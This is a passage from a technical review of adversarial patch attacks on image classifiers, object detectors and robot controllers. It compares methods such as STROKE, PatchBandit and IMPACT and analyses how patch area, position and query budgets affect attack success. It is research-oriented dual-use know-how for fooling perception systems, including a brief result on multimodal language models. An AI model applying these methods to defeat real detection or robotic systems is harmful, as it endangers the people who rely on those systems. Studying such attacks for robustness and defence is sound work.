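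A cap is easier to tune than a penalty because the attacker sets the size directly. The right penalty weight depends on the scale of the attack loss, the model and the image, and finding it usually takes several runs. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, while a method that works directly with the limit can need only one.

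The method they use as an example adjusts λ automatically. For a patch, the update after each step would be

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (footprint − cap))

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the mark is too large and falls when it is smaller than the cap. In a classification task where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%, Ramirez and colleagues came within one percentage point of that target with 15 of 20 step sizes and with none of 20 fixed weights. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight. On their sine and cosine problem, the simple update does not converge, and the method needs extra damping to reach the solution.

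Many attacks can enforce a cap without tuning a penalty weight. An attacker can cut a scratch to the permitted length, or keep only as many squares of a mask as the cap allows. Ramirez and colleagues recommend this direct approach whenever the limit is easy to enforce. They consider penalties suitable for soft preferences, such as wanting a smaller mark but no particular size.

Caps also make results easier to compare across images, because every attack has the same maximum area. With a penalty, both the size and the outcome vary from image to image, so an average area can hide a few very large marks. Zhu and colleagues address this by counting only successes below a set size.

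Neither a cap nor a penalty reliably finds the smallest successful mark. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a random search that uses only the model's outputs, always changes as many pixels as its budget allows, because larger changes should lead to success sooner, so a generous cap produces an unnecessarily large mark on easy images. Against YOLOv5, MohajerAnsari and colleagues succeeded on 71% of images with a fixed patch covering 14.8% of the image, and on 48% with one covering 3.7%. The smaller patch, a quarter of the area, would probably have been enough for many of the images on which the larger one succeeded.

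An attacker who wants the smallest mark can run a capped attack repeatedly, lowering the cap after each success and raising it after each failure. If a 4% mark works, four more runs, each halving the remaining range, find the smallest working size to within 0.25 percentage points, unless a run fails because the search missed a mark that works.

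## Keeping the area small without gradients

An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can still penalise area, because they can compute the size of each mark without the model and add λ times that size to the score the model returns. They lack the gradient of the attack loss, which a white-box attacker uses to adjust thousands of mask entries at once. Measuring that gradient one entry at a time takes one query, meaning one image submitted to the model, per entry, so a pixel-by-pixel mask on a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176 queries for a single step.

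Most black-box attacks instead try candidate marks and keep those that help. Such a search can respect an area cap without extra queries by proposing only marks that fit, which is why *Sparse-RS* recommends random search for sparse attacks. A penalty is less convenient because the attacker has to find a suitable λ, and every trial run uses more queries. Black-box attacks therefore usually fix the area in advance, or start with a small mark and enlarge it when the search stops making progress.

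### Queries as a second cost

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, give several reasons for an attacker to use few queries. Each query may cost money, and an attacker who needs fewer can attack more images. A long series of nearly identical images can also reveal the attack to whoever runs the model. Researchers therefore give each attack a query budget, often between 5,000 and 50,000 queries per image, and count it as a failure if it hasn't succeeded within that limit.

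Average query counts can mislead because many papers count each failed attack as using the full budget. Patch-RS, the version of *Sparse-RS* that searches for a single patch, averaged 2,808 queries against ResNet-50 with a budget of 10,000, but its median was 438. It failed on 20.5% of images, which added about 2,050 queries to the average. The successful attacks averaged roughly 950 queries.

### Patches of fixed size

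Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, tried both an area penalty and fixed sizes. Their monochrome attack places three plain rectangles on the image. A small network, the agent, gives probabilities for each corner coordinate in turn, and the attack draws the coordinates at random from them. In an untargeted attack, the agent then receives the reward

ln(1 − p) − area/σ²

where p is the probability the classifier gives the true label and σ sets how much the area counts. Training makes choices that earned a high reward more likely. The reward is just a number, so the area term does not have to be differentiable.

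Their textured attack has no area term. It uses square patches of a fixed size and cuts their content from a library of 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. It adds one patch at a time, training a new agent for each, until the attack works or reaches a maximum number of patches. These are the results of untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with at most 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Average area | Average queries |
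|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, earlier random search | 18.1% | 10,000 |
| Grey rectangles, agent with area term | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Coloured rectangles, agent with area term | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Up to four textured patches of 4% each | 5.1% | 1,137 |
| Up to eight textured patches of 2% each | 3.1% | 983 |

All five attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.4% or less. The textured patches covered the least area and needed the fewest queries, but this isn't evidence against the area term, because the content of the patches changed too. With patches that each cover 2% of the image, an average area of 3.1% means that a typical attack needed only one or two.

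A fixed patch size also sets a minimum area. Against a network trained to resist faint perturbations, the coloured rectangles covered 0.48% of the image, while the smaller textured patches, each fixed at 2% of the image, covered 2.9%. The rectangles took 9,287 queries, compared with 867 for the textured patches.

In targeted attacks, plain rectangles mostly failed. The coloured ones produced the target label on 25.9% of images while covering 18.5% of the area. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues explain that a plain rectangle removes information but adds nothing that points to the target. Textured patches worked, and here a smaller total area took more queries:

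| Size of each textured patch | Success | Average total area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| 4% | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| 10% | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |

Halving the total area from 15.4% to 7.8% roughly quadrupled the number of queries.

Patch-RS uses one square patch and doesn't need a library of textures. It starts with randomly placed squares of strong colour inside the patch. Each step tries moving the patch to a nearby position or changing the colour of a small square inside it, and keeps the change only if the attack loss improves. The moves and the squares get smaller as the search goes on.

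With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.8% of the image, Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images. A white-box attack with a patch of the same size, which could also choose its position, reached 82.2%. The lack of gradients matters far more in targeted attacks, where the attacker wants a particular label. With patches of 40 by 40 pixels, targeted Patch-RS succeeded on 55.6% of images even with 50,000 queries, while the white-box attack succeeded on 94.8%.

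*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) searches jointly for the shape, position, number and content of several irregular patches. The first phase optimises the mask and the content together using differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones by adding the difference between two members to a third. A compact encoding reduces the number of variables in this phase. The second phase refines only the content, with another evolutionary method. A further procedure merges nearby regions into connected pieces that could be made as physical patches.

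This flexibility takes a lot of computing time. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same images and hardware, with ResNet-50 as the target, a nominal area of 2% and a limit of 10,000 queries. IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% of images with an average of 839 queries, and Patch-RS succeeded on 92.4% with an average of 1,557. However, IMPACT took 22.5 seconds per image, while Patch-RS took 0.77. The paper's own attack succeeded on 98.4% with 796 queries and took 0.22 seconds.

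### Adding strokes, then replacing them

STROKE draws thin, filled rectangles at any angle. Each stroke has six properties: two centre coordinates, an angle, a length, a width and a colour. The length and width stay fixed during an attack. In the main untargeted tests, strokes are 24 pixels long and either one pixel wide, for a nominal area of 1%, or two pixels wide, for 2%. About 21 non-overlapping strokes reach either limit.

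The attack has two phases:

1. **Adding.** The attack draws 25 random strokes, tests each one on top of the current image, and keeps the one that leaves the true label with the lowest probability. It keeps the best of the 25 even if none of them helps.
2. **Replacing.** Once the coverage reaches the limit, the attack stops adding strokes. It removes one stroke, tests 25 random replacements, and keeps the best replacement only if it improves on the old stroke. It then moves on to the next stroke, and returns to the first after the last.

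An untargeted attack on an image ends as soon as the classifier gives a wrong label. These are the success rates with up to 10,000 queries, where TPA is the textured attack from *PatchAttack*:

| Classifier | Nominal area | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 92.8% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 98.4% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 57.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1% | 100% | 94.6% | 92.4% | 56.2% |
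| VGG-16 | 2% | 100% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 86.2% | 48.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 55.2% |

Only the STROKE column comes from new experiments. Gupta and colleagues took the other figures from the IMPACT paper. When they reran Patch-RS, it succeeded on 83.3% of images on ResNet-50 with an area of 1%, compared with the published 88.2%, and on 94.3% on ViT-B/16 with an area of 2%, compared with the published 91.8%. These reruns differ from the published figures by 4.9 and 2.5 percentage points, while STROKE leads IMPACT on ResNet-50 by 2.8 points at 1% and 2.0 points at 2%. This lead could come from differences in set-up, although STROKE was also ahead in the matched run at 2%. In targeted attacks at a nominal 2%, IMPACT did better on ResNet-50 (57.8% against 43.0%), and STROKE did much better on VGG-16 (80.0% against 35.4%).

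The area limits aren't equivalent either. STROKE switches from adding to replacing when the *average* coverage of a batch of images reaches the limit, so a single image may exceed it. The average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded. Their marks no longer grow, so the hardest images get the most extra area. Suppose the limit is 1% and the attack succeeds on half the images with marks that cover 0.4%. It then keeps adding strokes to the other half until their marks cover 1.6%, unless it first reaches a separate limit on the number of strokes.

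On VGG-16, the area limit may never have taken effect. With a nominal area limit of 1%, the attack needed 231 queries on average. At 25 queries per stroke, that is about ten strokes, which cover less than 0.5% of the image. If all 500 test images ran as one batch, their average coverage never reached 1%, and any image that needed more than 21 strokes could exceed the limit. The typical mark was much smaller than the nominal area. However, the 100% success rate doesn't show that a strict cap of 1% would be enough for every image.

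Gupta and colleagues also tested the attack without its replacing phase, using strokes of 18 by 2 pixels on ResNet-50:

| Nominal area | Adding only | Adding and replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64.0% | 84.6% |
| 2% | 95.6% | 99.4% |

Replacing strokes matters most when the coverage limit is small, because a bad early stroke then takes up a larger share of the allowed area. But the two versions also used different numbers of queries. The adding-only version stops when it reaches the coverage limit, which at 1% takes about 14 strokes and 350 queries if no image succeeds early, while the full version can use up to 10,000. A fairer comparison would restart the adding phase with new random strokes until it had used the same number of queries.

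The shape of the marks made less difference. All the shapes below cover about 36 pixels each, and the nominal area is 2%:

| Shape | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 18 by 2 pixels | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Ellipse, 13.6 by 3.4 pixels | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Ellipse, 9.6 by 4.8 pixels | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| Circle, 6.8 pixels across | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Square, 6 by 6 pixels | 93.0% | 96.0% |

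On ResNet-50, thin strokes beat squares by 6.4 percentage points and needed about half as many queries. But circles, which are hardly more elongated than squares, came within 2.6 points of the thin strokes, and long ellipses did no better than circles. On ViT-B/16, all five shapes were within two points of each other. The search seems to work with almost any small shape, and the evidence that thinness helps is limited to one classifier.

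Splitting the area into more strokes may help at the tighter limit, a nominal 1%. There, strokes of 24 by 1 pixels succeeded on 92.8% of images, compared with 84.6% for strokes of 18 by 2. Each narrower stroke covers a third less area, so the attack can place about 21 of them instead of 14. Colour had a small effect. Randomly coloured strokes of 24 by 2 pixels succeeded on 98.4% of images, and plain white ones on 95.2%. These figures are all for digital images and undefended classifiers. STROKE did much worse through a phone camera and against the defence PatchGuard.

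### Growing the patch when progress stalls

STROKE grows its mark at a steady pace until it reaches the limit. PatchBandit, the attack that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in June 2026, enlarges its patch only when the search stops making progress. Its target is a detector, and its aim is to suppress the label that the detector originally reported with the most confidence. Each round goes as follows:

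1. **Choose a position.** The attack divides the image into a grid and describes each cell by a few features, such as its overlap with an object and how much texture it contains. It predicts each cell's value as a weighted sum of the features. The weights are uncertain, so the attack draws them at random from its current estimate and picks the cell that looks best. This method, called Thompson sampling, explores widely at first and settles down as the estimate improves.
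2. **Adjust the content.** The attack adds random noise to several copies of the patch, submits them all, and moves the patch towards the copies that lowered the detector's confidence most.
3. **Check for success.** The confidence must have fallen by at least 0.25 and be no higher than 0.10.
4. **Grow if necessary.** If the best result hasn't improved for a set number of rounds, the attack stretches the patch to the next size and continues.

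The first step contributes little. When the attack ignored the features, its success rate rose from 77.5% to 78.9% on YOLOv5 and from 59.1% to 61.3% on YOLOS, a transformer-based detector, and was almost unchanged on Faster R-CNN (89.6% instead of 89.7%). The features also use the true box around the object, which a real attacker would have to replace with the detector's own box.

The size of the patch matters much more. This table compares the growing patch with one that is 160 pixels square from the start:

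| Detector | Patch | Success | Median area | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Growing | 77.5% | 8.3% | 1,079 |
| | Fixed | 71.1% | 14.8% | 133 |
| Faster R-CNN | Growing | 89.7% | 0.9% | 177 |
| | Fixed | 79.6% | 14.8% | 111 |
| YOLOS | Growing | 59.1% | 8.3% | 290 |
| | Fixed | 55.4% | 14.8% | 35 |

The growing patch covers less area and succeeds more often on all three detectors, but needs more queries. On Faster R-CNN it is clearly the better choice, with a sixteenth of the median area for 60% more queries. On YOLOv5, it reduces the area by less than half and needs eight times as many queries.

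Starting small probably raises the success rate because the search finds good small patches more easily, even though the best large patch is at least as good as the best small one. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 colour values to adjust, while one of 160 by 160 has 76,800, and random noise gives a much poorer estimate of how to adjust them when there are more values. Stretching a promising small patch also gives the search a better starting point at the next size.

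The paper is inconsistent about the number of queries. Its main results give 1,079 for the growing patch on YOLOv5, but its text and another table give 49. For Faster R-CNN, the two figures are 177 and 8. Each larger figure is 22 times the smaller one, plus one. The same is true of the fixed patch, with 133 and 6 on YOLOv5 and 111 and 5 on Faster R-CNN. The smaller figures are therefore almost certainly rounds of 22 queries, with one more query for the original image. The YOLOS figures are the same in both tables and don't fit this pattern. If they are also rounds, the growing patch needed about 6,400 queries on YOLOS and the fixed one about 770.

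MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe PatchBandit as more than a thousand times as efficient as an earlier black-box attack that used about 110,000 queries, but its 1,079 queries are only about a hundred times fewer. The earlier attack also produced one patch for use on many images, whereas PatchBandit starts again for each image.

The share of images on which the attack had succeeded by each patch size was:

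| Patch size reached | Share of image | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.9% | 20–30% | 50–60% | not given |
| 80 pixels | 3.7% | 43–50% | 70–80% | 40–42% |
| 160 pixels | 14.8% | 65–70% | 86–87% | about 60% |

The ranges cover several versions of the attack. The top of the YOLOv5 range is lower than the 77.5% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference. Patches that were 80 pixels square from the start succeeded on 48.2% of images on YOLOv5, 66.2% on Faster R-CNN and 36.0% on YOLOS. The growing patch had done about as well or better by the time it reached that size, so starting smaller did not reduce its success.

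The number of rounds the attack waits before enlarging its area acts much like a penalty weight. A longer wait allows more attempts at each small size, which keeps the area down but uses more queries. Shortening the wait cut the median number of queries on YOLOv5 from 1,079 to 529, with the same median area and almost the same success rate. On Faster R-CNN, the median number of queries fell only from 177 to 155, and the median area more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2.1%. On YOLOS, the area rose from 8.3% to 14.8%.

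MohajerAnsari and colleagues also multiply the median area by the median number of queries to get a single score, where lower is better. Halving the area therefore exactly offsets doubling the queries. The large fixed patch scores better on YOLOv5, and would suit an attacker who pays for queries and doesn't mind being noticed.

### Shrinking a patch that already works

Growing a patch depends on seeing the model's scores, which show whether the attack is making progress. If the attacker sees only the top label, every unsuccessful patch looks the same. But the attacker still knows the exact area of each successful patch and can try to reduce it. Chen and colleagues therefore minimise the number of covered pixels while requiring that the model still give the wrong label.

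The DevoPatch attack takes the patch's content from an image that the model already assigns to the target label. If the target is "toaster", the attack copies a rectangle from a picture of a toaster into the same position in the original image. A rectangle that covers the whole image always works, because it replaces the original entirely. The attack then looks for smaller rectangles that still work. Each rectangle is defined by two opposite corners, so the search adjusts only four integers, using a form of differential evolution adapted to integers.

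This greatly simplifies the search, but it leaves the content of the patch unoptimised. Minimising the area is also essential, because a successful attack means little if the rectangle is large enough to show a recognisable toaster.

### Searching for a set of trade-offs

Each attack described so far returns one mark per run. An evolutionary search can instead keep a population of marks with different areas. One mark dominates another if it is at least as good on both area and attack loss and better on one of them. The marks that no other mark dominates form the Pareto front, and the attacker can choose among them after the search. The front can include marks that no penalty weight λ selects. The 2% mark in the earlier example is on the front because every smaller mark has a higher attack loss.

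*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search to hide vehicles from detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The patch is a disc or an oval divided like a dartboard, and each cell is made of a real material with its own colour and heat emission. Choosing materials from a list is a discrete problem, so gradients don't apply directly. The search has three objectives: a low attack loss, colours close to the background, and a small area. It also caps the patch at 30% of the box around the vehicle.

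At the end, however, the attack returns the candidate with the lowest attack loss and ignores the other two objectives, so the area objective only affects which candidates survive during the search. The returned patch is probably close to the cap, because in a separate test patches covering 10% of the vehicle were too weak, while those covering 30% succeeded more than 70% of the time on all three datasets. The search also takes a lot of computation. To produce one patch for use in many scenes, it evaluates 60 candidates in each of 80 generations, on 15 scene views each time, for a total of about 72,000 pairs of images.

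Williams and Li (2023), in *Black-Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi-Objective Optimisation*, found that the usual definition of dominance can hinder an attack. Their attack changes scattered pixels and minimises both the attack loss and the size of the change. Under the usual definition, a nearly unchanged image survives even if it is far from fooling the model, because hardly any other candidate has a smaller change. Their population has only two members, so such an image can take up half of it.

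They therefore changed the rule. A successful attack always beats an unsuccessful one. If both succeed, the smaller one wins, and if both fail, the one with the lower loss wins. In targeted attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 1,000 queries, this raised the success rate from 8.4% to 83.3%. In untargeted attacks it made little difference (85.4% compared with 84.3%).

The new rule ranks all attacks in a single order, so the search no longer produces a range of trade-offs, but it does shrink attacks below the cap on changed pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a cap of 24 pixels, untargeted attacks changed 17.6 on average, compared with 22.5 for a version of *Sparse-RS* that Williams and Li adapted to use the same rule. On ImageNet, with a cap of 150 pixels and 5,000 queries, the averages against a ResNet were much closer, at 131 and 134.

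## How attack success changes with area

If an attacker could always find the best patch or overlay of a given area, each image would have a threshold area below which the attack fails and above which it succeeds, because extra area never hurts the best attack. The success rate at a given area would then be the share of images whose threshold is no larger than that area. The rate rises steeply over the range where many images have their thresholds, and levels off once only the most resistant images are left. Real searches don't always find a patch or overlay that works, so measured rates are lower than this ideal.

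### Measured curves

Four experiments on classifiers and detectors varied the size of a patch without any area penalty. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) covered the widest range of sizes. It trained a network to generate patches that make ResNet-50 give a chosen label, and placed them where a heatmap showed that the image most affects that label. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) attacked small pictures of digits and clothing. It optimised a separate patch at every possible position in each picture, aiming for a label to which the model gave a very low probability. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (Shao, 2023) enlarged one finished patch by interpolation. *Suppress with a Patch* (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022) trained patches to hide every object in any image from the detector YOLOv3.

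| Test | Share of the image covered | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Kazoom and colleagues, photographs | 0.13%, 0.51%, 2.0%, 8.2%, 33% | 5%, 68%, 94%, 99.98%, 100% |
| McCoyd and colleagues, digits | 2.0%, 4.6%, 8.2% | 19%, 45%, 80% |
| McCoyd and colleagues, clothing | 2.0%, 3.2%, 4.6% | 27%, 50%, 60% |
| Shao, photographs | 9.8%, 14.1%, 19.1%, 25.0% | 74.2%, 83.4%, 87.4%, 88.4% |
| Pavlitskaya and colleagues, detection | below 2.1%, 5.8% | at most 50%, over 90% |

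Only the first row shows a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. The digits and clothing tests stop during the rise, and the enlarged patch is already near its plateau at the smallest size. Its first enlargement adds 4.3 percentage points of area and 9.2 points of success, while the last adds 5.9 points of area and only 1.0 point of success. Some of this levelling off comes from stretching the pattern, since Shao found that a patch trained at the larger size does better than an enlarged one. The detector test used only eight images, so the position of its rise is approximate.

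The figures from Kazoom and colleagues also need some caution. They report that patches of the smallest size caused a wrong label of any kind 19% of the time. This is lower than the model's 25% error rate without a patch, even though the printed formula counts those errors as successes, so the real counting rule must be different. The table above gives the rate for the chosen label, which a model rarely produces by accident. Some larger patches also did worse than smaller ones. With random placement on the classifier DenseNet-121, success fell from 29% to 15% when the patch grew from 32 to 64 pixels square, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

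### Robot controllers

Two tests from 2026 measured how patch size affects systems that control robots. The better controlled one is by Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TAPDreamer*. Their target, FastWAM, learns to predict how a scene will change and uses what it has learned to choose the robot's movements. The attacker needs only the system's image encoder, which is public, and six frames from one task. The resulting patch stays the same in all 40 simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each, so every size has 2,000 trials. For comparison, Lu and colleagues put patches of random noise with the same size in the same place:

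| Patch area | Tasks completed with random patch | Tasks completed with optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 3.35% | 90.80% | 65.60% |
| 3.96% | 89.25% | 3.85% |

The robot completed 97.65% of trials without a patch. It completed 28% fewer trials with the smaller optimised patch than with the random patch, and 96% fewer at the larger size, although the area grew by less than a fifth. The random patch had almost the same effect at both sizes, so covering more of the scene can't explain the difference.

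The percentages refer to an input that joins two camera views side by side. The patch appears in only one view and covers 6.7% or 7.9% of it.

The sudden drop may occur because the patch disturbs every scene in the same way. Lu and colleagues compared the changes that a somewhat larger patch caused in the encoder's output during different tasks. The median cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means that two changes point in the same direction, compared with 0.60 for a random patch. If the disturbance is the same in all tasks, they should also fail at about the same patch size. The exact size is less certain because the test seems to use a single optimised patch at each size, and another run might have crossed the threshold at a smaller or larger size.

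*Hidden in Plain Sight* repeated its size test with three random seeds. The robot's failure rate was modest with patches covering up to 1% of the image, then rose to 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% above that. Results varied most across seeds between 2% and 3%, where the curve is steep. The paper counts every failed task as a success for the attack, including those the robot would have failed anyway. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary picture in its place. The adversarial pattern may therefore have caused few of the failures at the low end of the curve.

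Attack success rises more gradually with area when the attacker has to optimise the patch on a different model from the one being attacked. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), the robot completed 79.75%, 61.5%, 39% and 20.75% of its tasks when patches covered 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. There is less evidence for multimodal language models. *PhysPatch* tested three patch sizes on 100 images and found that larger patches succeeded more often on four such models, including GPT-4o.

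### How position shifts the curve

A small patch in the right place can be more effective than a much larger one in the wrong place. The table adds smaller versions of the ready-made patch that Kimhi and colleagues tested against ResNet-50 for their PatchMap dataset. "Guided" means the patch covers the area that a separate network most confidently recognises as part of an object.

| Patch | Share of image | Random position | Guided position | Best position for each image |
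|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 pixels | 4.98% | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| 25 by 25 pixels | 1.25% | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 0.20% | not given | not given | 69% |

Going from 50 to 25 pixels halves the success rate at random positions but lowers it by only five percentage points at the best position. The last column probably makes small patches look more effective than they are. A small patch fits in more places, about 11,700 on the search grid compared with 7,700 for the largest, so it has more chances to succeed. Kimhi and colleagues didn't repeat the search with a plain grey square, which would show how many images change label when any small mark covers the wrong spot. They report 110 to 150 million model runs, enough for only about 1% of the placements they describe, so the averages must come from a small part of the dataset.

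McCoyd and colleagues found a similar gap even though they optimised a new patch for each position. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels has 529 possible positions on a digit image. The attack worked in at least one position on 45% of images, but on those images it worked in only 41 positions on average. An attacker who picked one position at random and optimised the patch there would therefore succeed about 3.5% of the time.

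Position matters less when the patch is large enough to work almost anywhere. With patches covering 6.25% of the image, Rao and colleagues reached an error rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 from one fixed position near a corner, so moving the patch could hardly raise it further. On traffic signs, the same fixed position gave an error rate of only 12.5%. Trying random positions raised it to 95.4%, and letting the patch move during the search raised it to 98.8%. However, these attacks had 33 attempts per image and needed only one success, so 95.4% is not the success rate of one randomly placed patch.

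This also helps explain an apparent disagreement. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, concluded that position makes little difference for a universal patch (one patch for use on any image) if it is trained at random positions. They tested 100 target labels. For the 15 easiest, success was 96% when the patch covered the part of the image that most influenced the classifier and 95% at random positions, which left little room for improvement. For the 15 hardest, success was 43% over the most influential part and 24% over the least influential.

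Choosing a good position is a different problem from making a patch that still works when moved. When Lu and colleagues optimised a separate patch for each of four corners of the camera view, the robot failed every task with each patch. But when they moved the upper-left patch to the other corners unchanged, the robot completed 93.5% to 95% of its tasks, about as many as with random noise. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained a patch at one fixed position, where it succeeded 95% of the time, but shifting it by one pixel cut that to about 18%. A patch trained at random positions succeeded 73.5% of the time wherever it was. An attacker who can't control the position must therefore use a larger patch or accept a lower success rate.

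### Models, labels and universal patches

The same patch can have very different effects on different models. At 50 pixels and random positions, the PatchMap patch fooled the classifier EfficientNet-B1 on 37% of images and ResNet-18 on 57%. The ranking of models can also change with size:

| Classifier | 50-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 22% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 35% |

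ResNet-18 would seem the more vulnerable of the two models if they were tested only at 50 pixels, but the less vulnerable if they were tested only at 25.

The target label can matter more than the model. With random placement, Fendley and colleagues' universal patches succeeded 95% of the time for the 15 easiest labels, 84% for the middle 15 and 35% for the 15 hardest. They suspect that properties of the target object, such as its usual size and how much its shape varies, affect the success rate, but they did not test this.

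Universal patches also need more area than patches made for one image, because they can't exploit each image's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the image-specific patches of Rao and colleagues caused errors on every test image, while a universal patch of the same size had a success rate of 74.8%. But the universal patch had the harder goal of producing one particular label rather than any wrong label, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of universality.

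### Why a patch weakens at another scale

Resizing a patch changes its pattern as well as its area. Suppose a patch contains a checkerboard of single black and white pixels. Shrinking it to half its width averages each block of four pixels, which leaves plain grey. Stripes eight pixels wide become four pixels wide, and the parts of the network that responded to the wide stripes may respond less to the narrow ones. Enlarging a patch preserves its broad shapes but stretches and smooths its fine texture.

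A patch's success can depend heavily on its fine texture. When Shao slightly blurred an ordinary patch by mixing each pixel with its immediate neighbours, its success rate fell from 89.4% to 47.8%. Adding the same amount to all its colour values, which preserves the texture, made almost no difference. Shao's enlarged patches still did better than the original, so the benefit of extra area must have outweighed the harm from interpolation.

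Fendley and colleagues report that shrinking a patch optimised at a large size weakens it less than enlarging one optimised at a small size. They attribute this to a patch with many pixels depending less on any one of them, so the optimisation finds broader patterns that survive at lower resolution. Even so, success dropped sharply once the patch's side was below 30% of the image's (9% of the area). That threshold is far above those of Kazoom and colleagues, who chose the patch's position for each image.

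PatchMap's curve also combines the two effects, because Kimhi and colleagues shrank patches optimised at 50 pixels. Patches optimised at 10 or 25 pixels might do better at those sizes.

Training a patch at many sizes makes it more tolerant of resizing but can reduce its average success. Pavlitskaya and colleagues varied the patch's width between 60 and 120 pixels during training, along with its colours and rotation, to prepare it for printing. The average success rate was 56.1%, compared with 73.5% when they varied only the position. They didn't test the effect of varying size separately.

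### Does area explain the progress in attacks?

In *Area is all you need*, Niederhut (2023) argued that published attacks had become more successful mainly because they had grown larger. The argument starts with a table of earlier attempts to hide people from detectors, in which patches grew from part of a shirt to whole shirts and posters. But the table combines different measures of success, and even the comparable entries show no clear trend. In physical tests against YOLOv2, a patch on part of a shirt succeeded about 63% of the time, a whole-shirt design about 50%, and a large poster about 70%.

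Niederhut then tested the claim by experiment. One patch trained at 30% of the size of the box around a person and another at 20%. Niederhut printed both at two sizes, 35 by 25 centimetres and 25 by 19 centimetres, the second with 54% of the area of the first. One person wore each shirt in a six-second video, which provided about 200 frames. The table shows the share of frames in which YOLOv2 failed to detect the wearer:

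| Patch | Printed large | Printed small |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the larger size | 43% | 22% |
| Trained at the smaller size | 0% | 2% |

For the first patch, roughly halving the area halved the success rate. But the pattern the optimiser produced mattered more than its printed size. The two large shirts had patches of equal area, yet their success rates differ by 43 percentage points, twice the difference between the large and small prints of the better patch. Niederhut nevertheless concludes from the whole table that total area is the larger factor.

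The experiment can't show why the second patch failed. Niederhut suggests that small patches make it hard to find useful gradients, which is plausible, but a single unlucky training run would give the same result. The 200 frames don't help, because they all show the same person and print within a few seconds. Treating them as independent makes the reported error margins too narrow. The experiment does show that this particular patch worked better when printed larger, for one wearer at two metres. A general claim would need tests with several wearers and several patches trained at each size.

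Two other experiments in the paper bear on the claim. In one, a small pattern repeated over the whole shirt hid the wearer in 89% of frames, about twice as often as the best single patch. But Niederhut optimised the repeated pattern as a whole, so its content changed along with its area. In the other, Niederhut printed three published designs on shirts, two of them covering most or all of the fabric. None hid the wearer from any of three detectors in any frame. The copies came from screenshots of the papers and may have lost important detail, but that would have made little difference if area were all that mattered.

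Later work also shows improvement at a fixed size. With a nominal area of 1% on ResNet-50, the black-box attacks in the STROKE comparison succeeded on between 51% and 93% of images. Area strongly affects success, and some published gains may well come from larger patches, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that larger patches account for most of the progress. Testing that claim would require re-optimising old and new attacks at the same sizes and running them on the same people and detectors.

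### Comparing attacks fairly

One way to compare two attacks is to measure their success at several matched areas. A single area isn't enough, because the curves of success against area may cross, as they do for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, or the area may fall on a plateau where every attack succeeds. The areas should be closest together where success rises fastest. Random seeds also make the most difference there, so each area needs several optimisation runs.

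The other way is to find the smallest successful area for each image, but failures must stay in the results. Suppose attack A fools a classifier on five of ten images, each with a patch covering 1% of the image, and fails on the rest. Attack B matches A on those five and fools the classifier on the other five with patches covering 4%. The average successful patch covers 1% of the image for A and 2.5% for B, so A looks better although B is at least as good on every image. Counting the images fooled at each size avoids this mistake. Both attacks have a 50% success rate with 1% patches, but with 4% patches B's rate rises to 100% while A's stays at 50%. A median also works if failures count as larger than any size tested.

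Either comparison is fair only if the attacks have the same task and the same opportunities:

- **Goal and images.** Both attacks need the same model, images and target labels, and both must be either universal or specific to one image.
- **Position.** If one attack can try thousands of positions and the other only one, the difference in success says little about their patches.
- **Resizing.** A study should specify whether it optimised a new patch at each size or resized an old one.
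- **Denominator.** Both areas must be shares of the same thing, such as the object, one camera view or a joined image.
- **Control.** An unoptimised patch of the same size in the same place shows how much of the effect comes from covering the scene.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues measure success against a control. They count the objects that YOLOv3 finds with a plain white patch in the image, then report the share it no longer finds when the adversarial patch replaces the white one.

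## Whether smaller attacks are harder to see and easier to defend against

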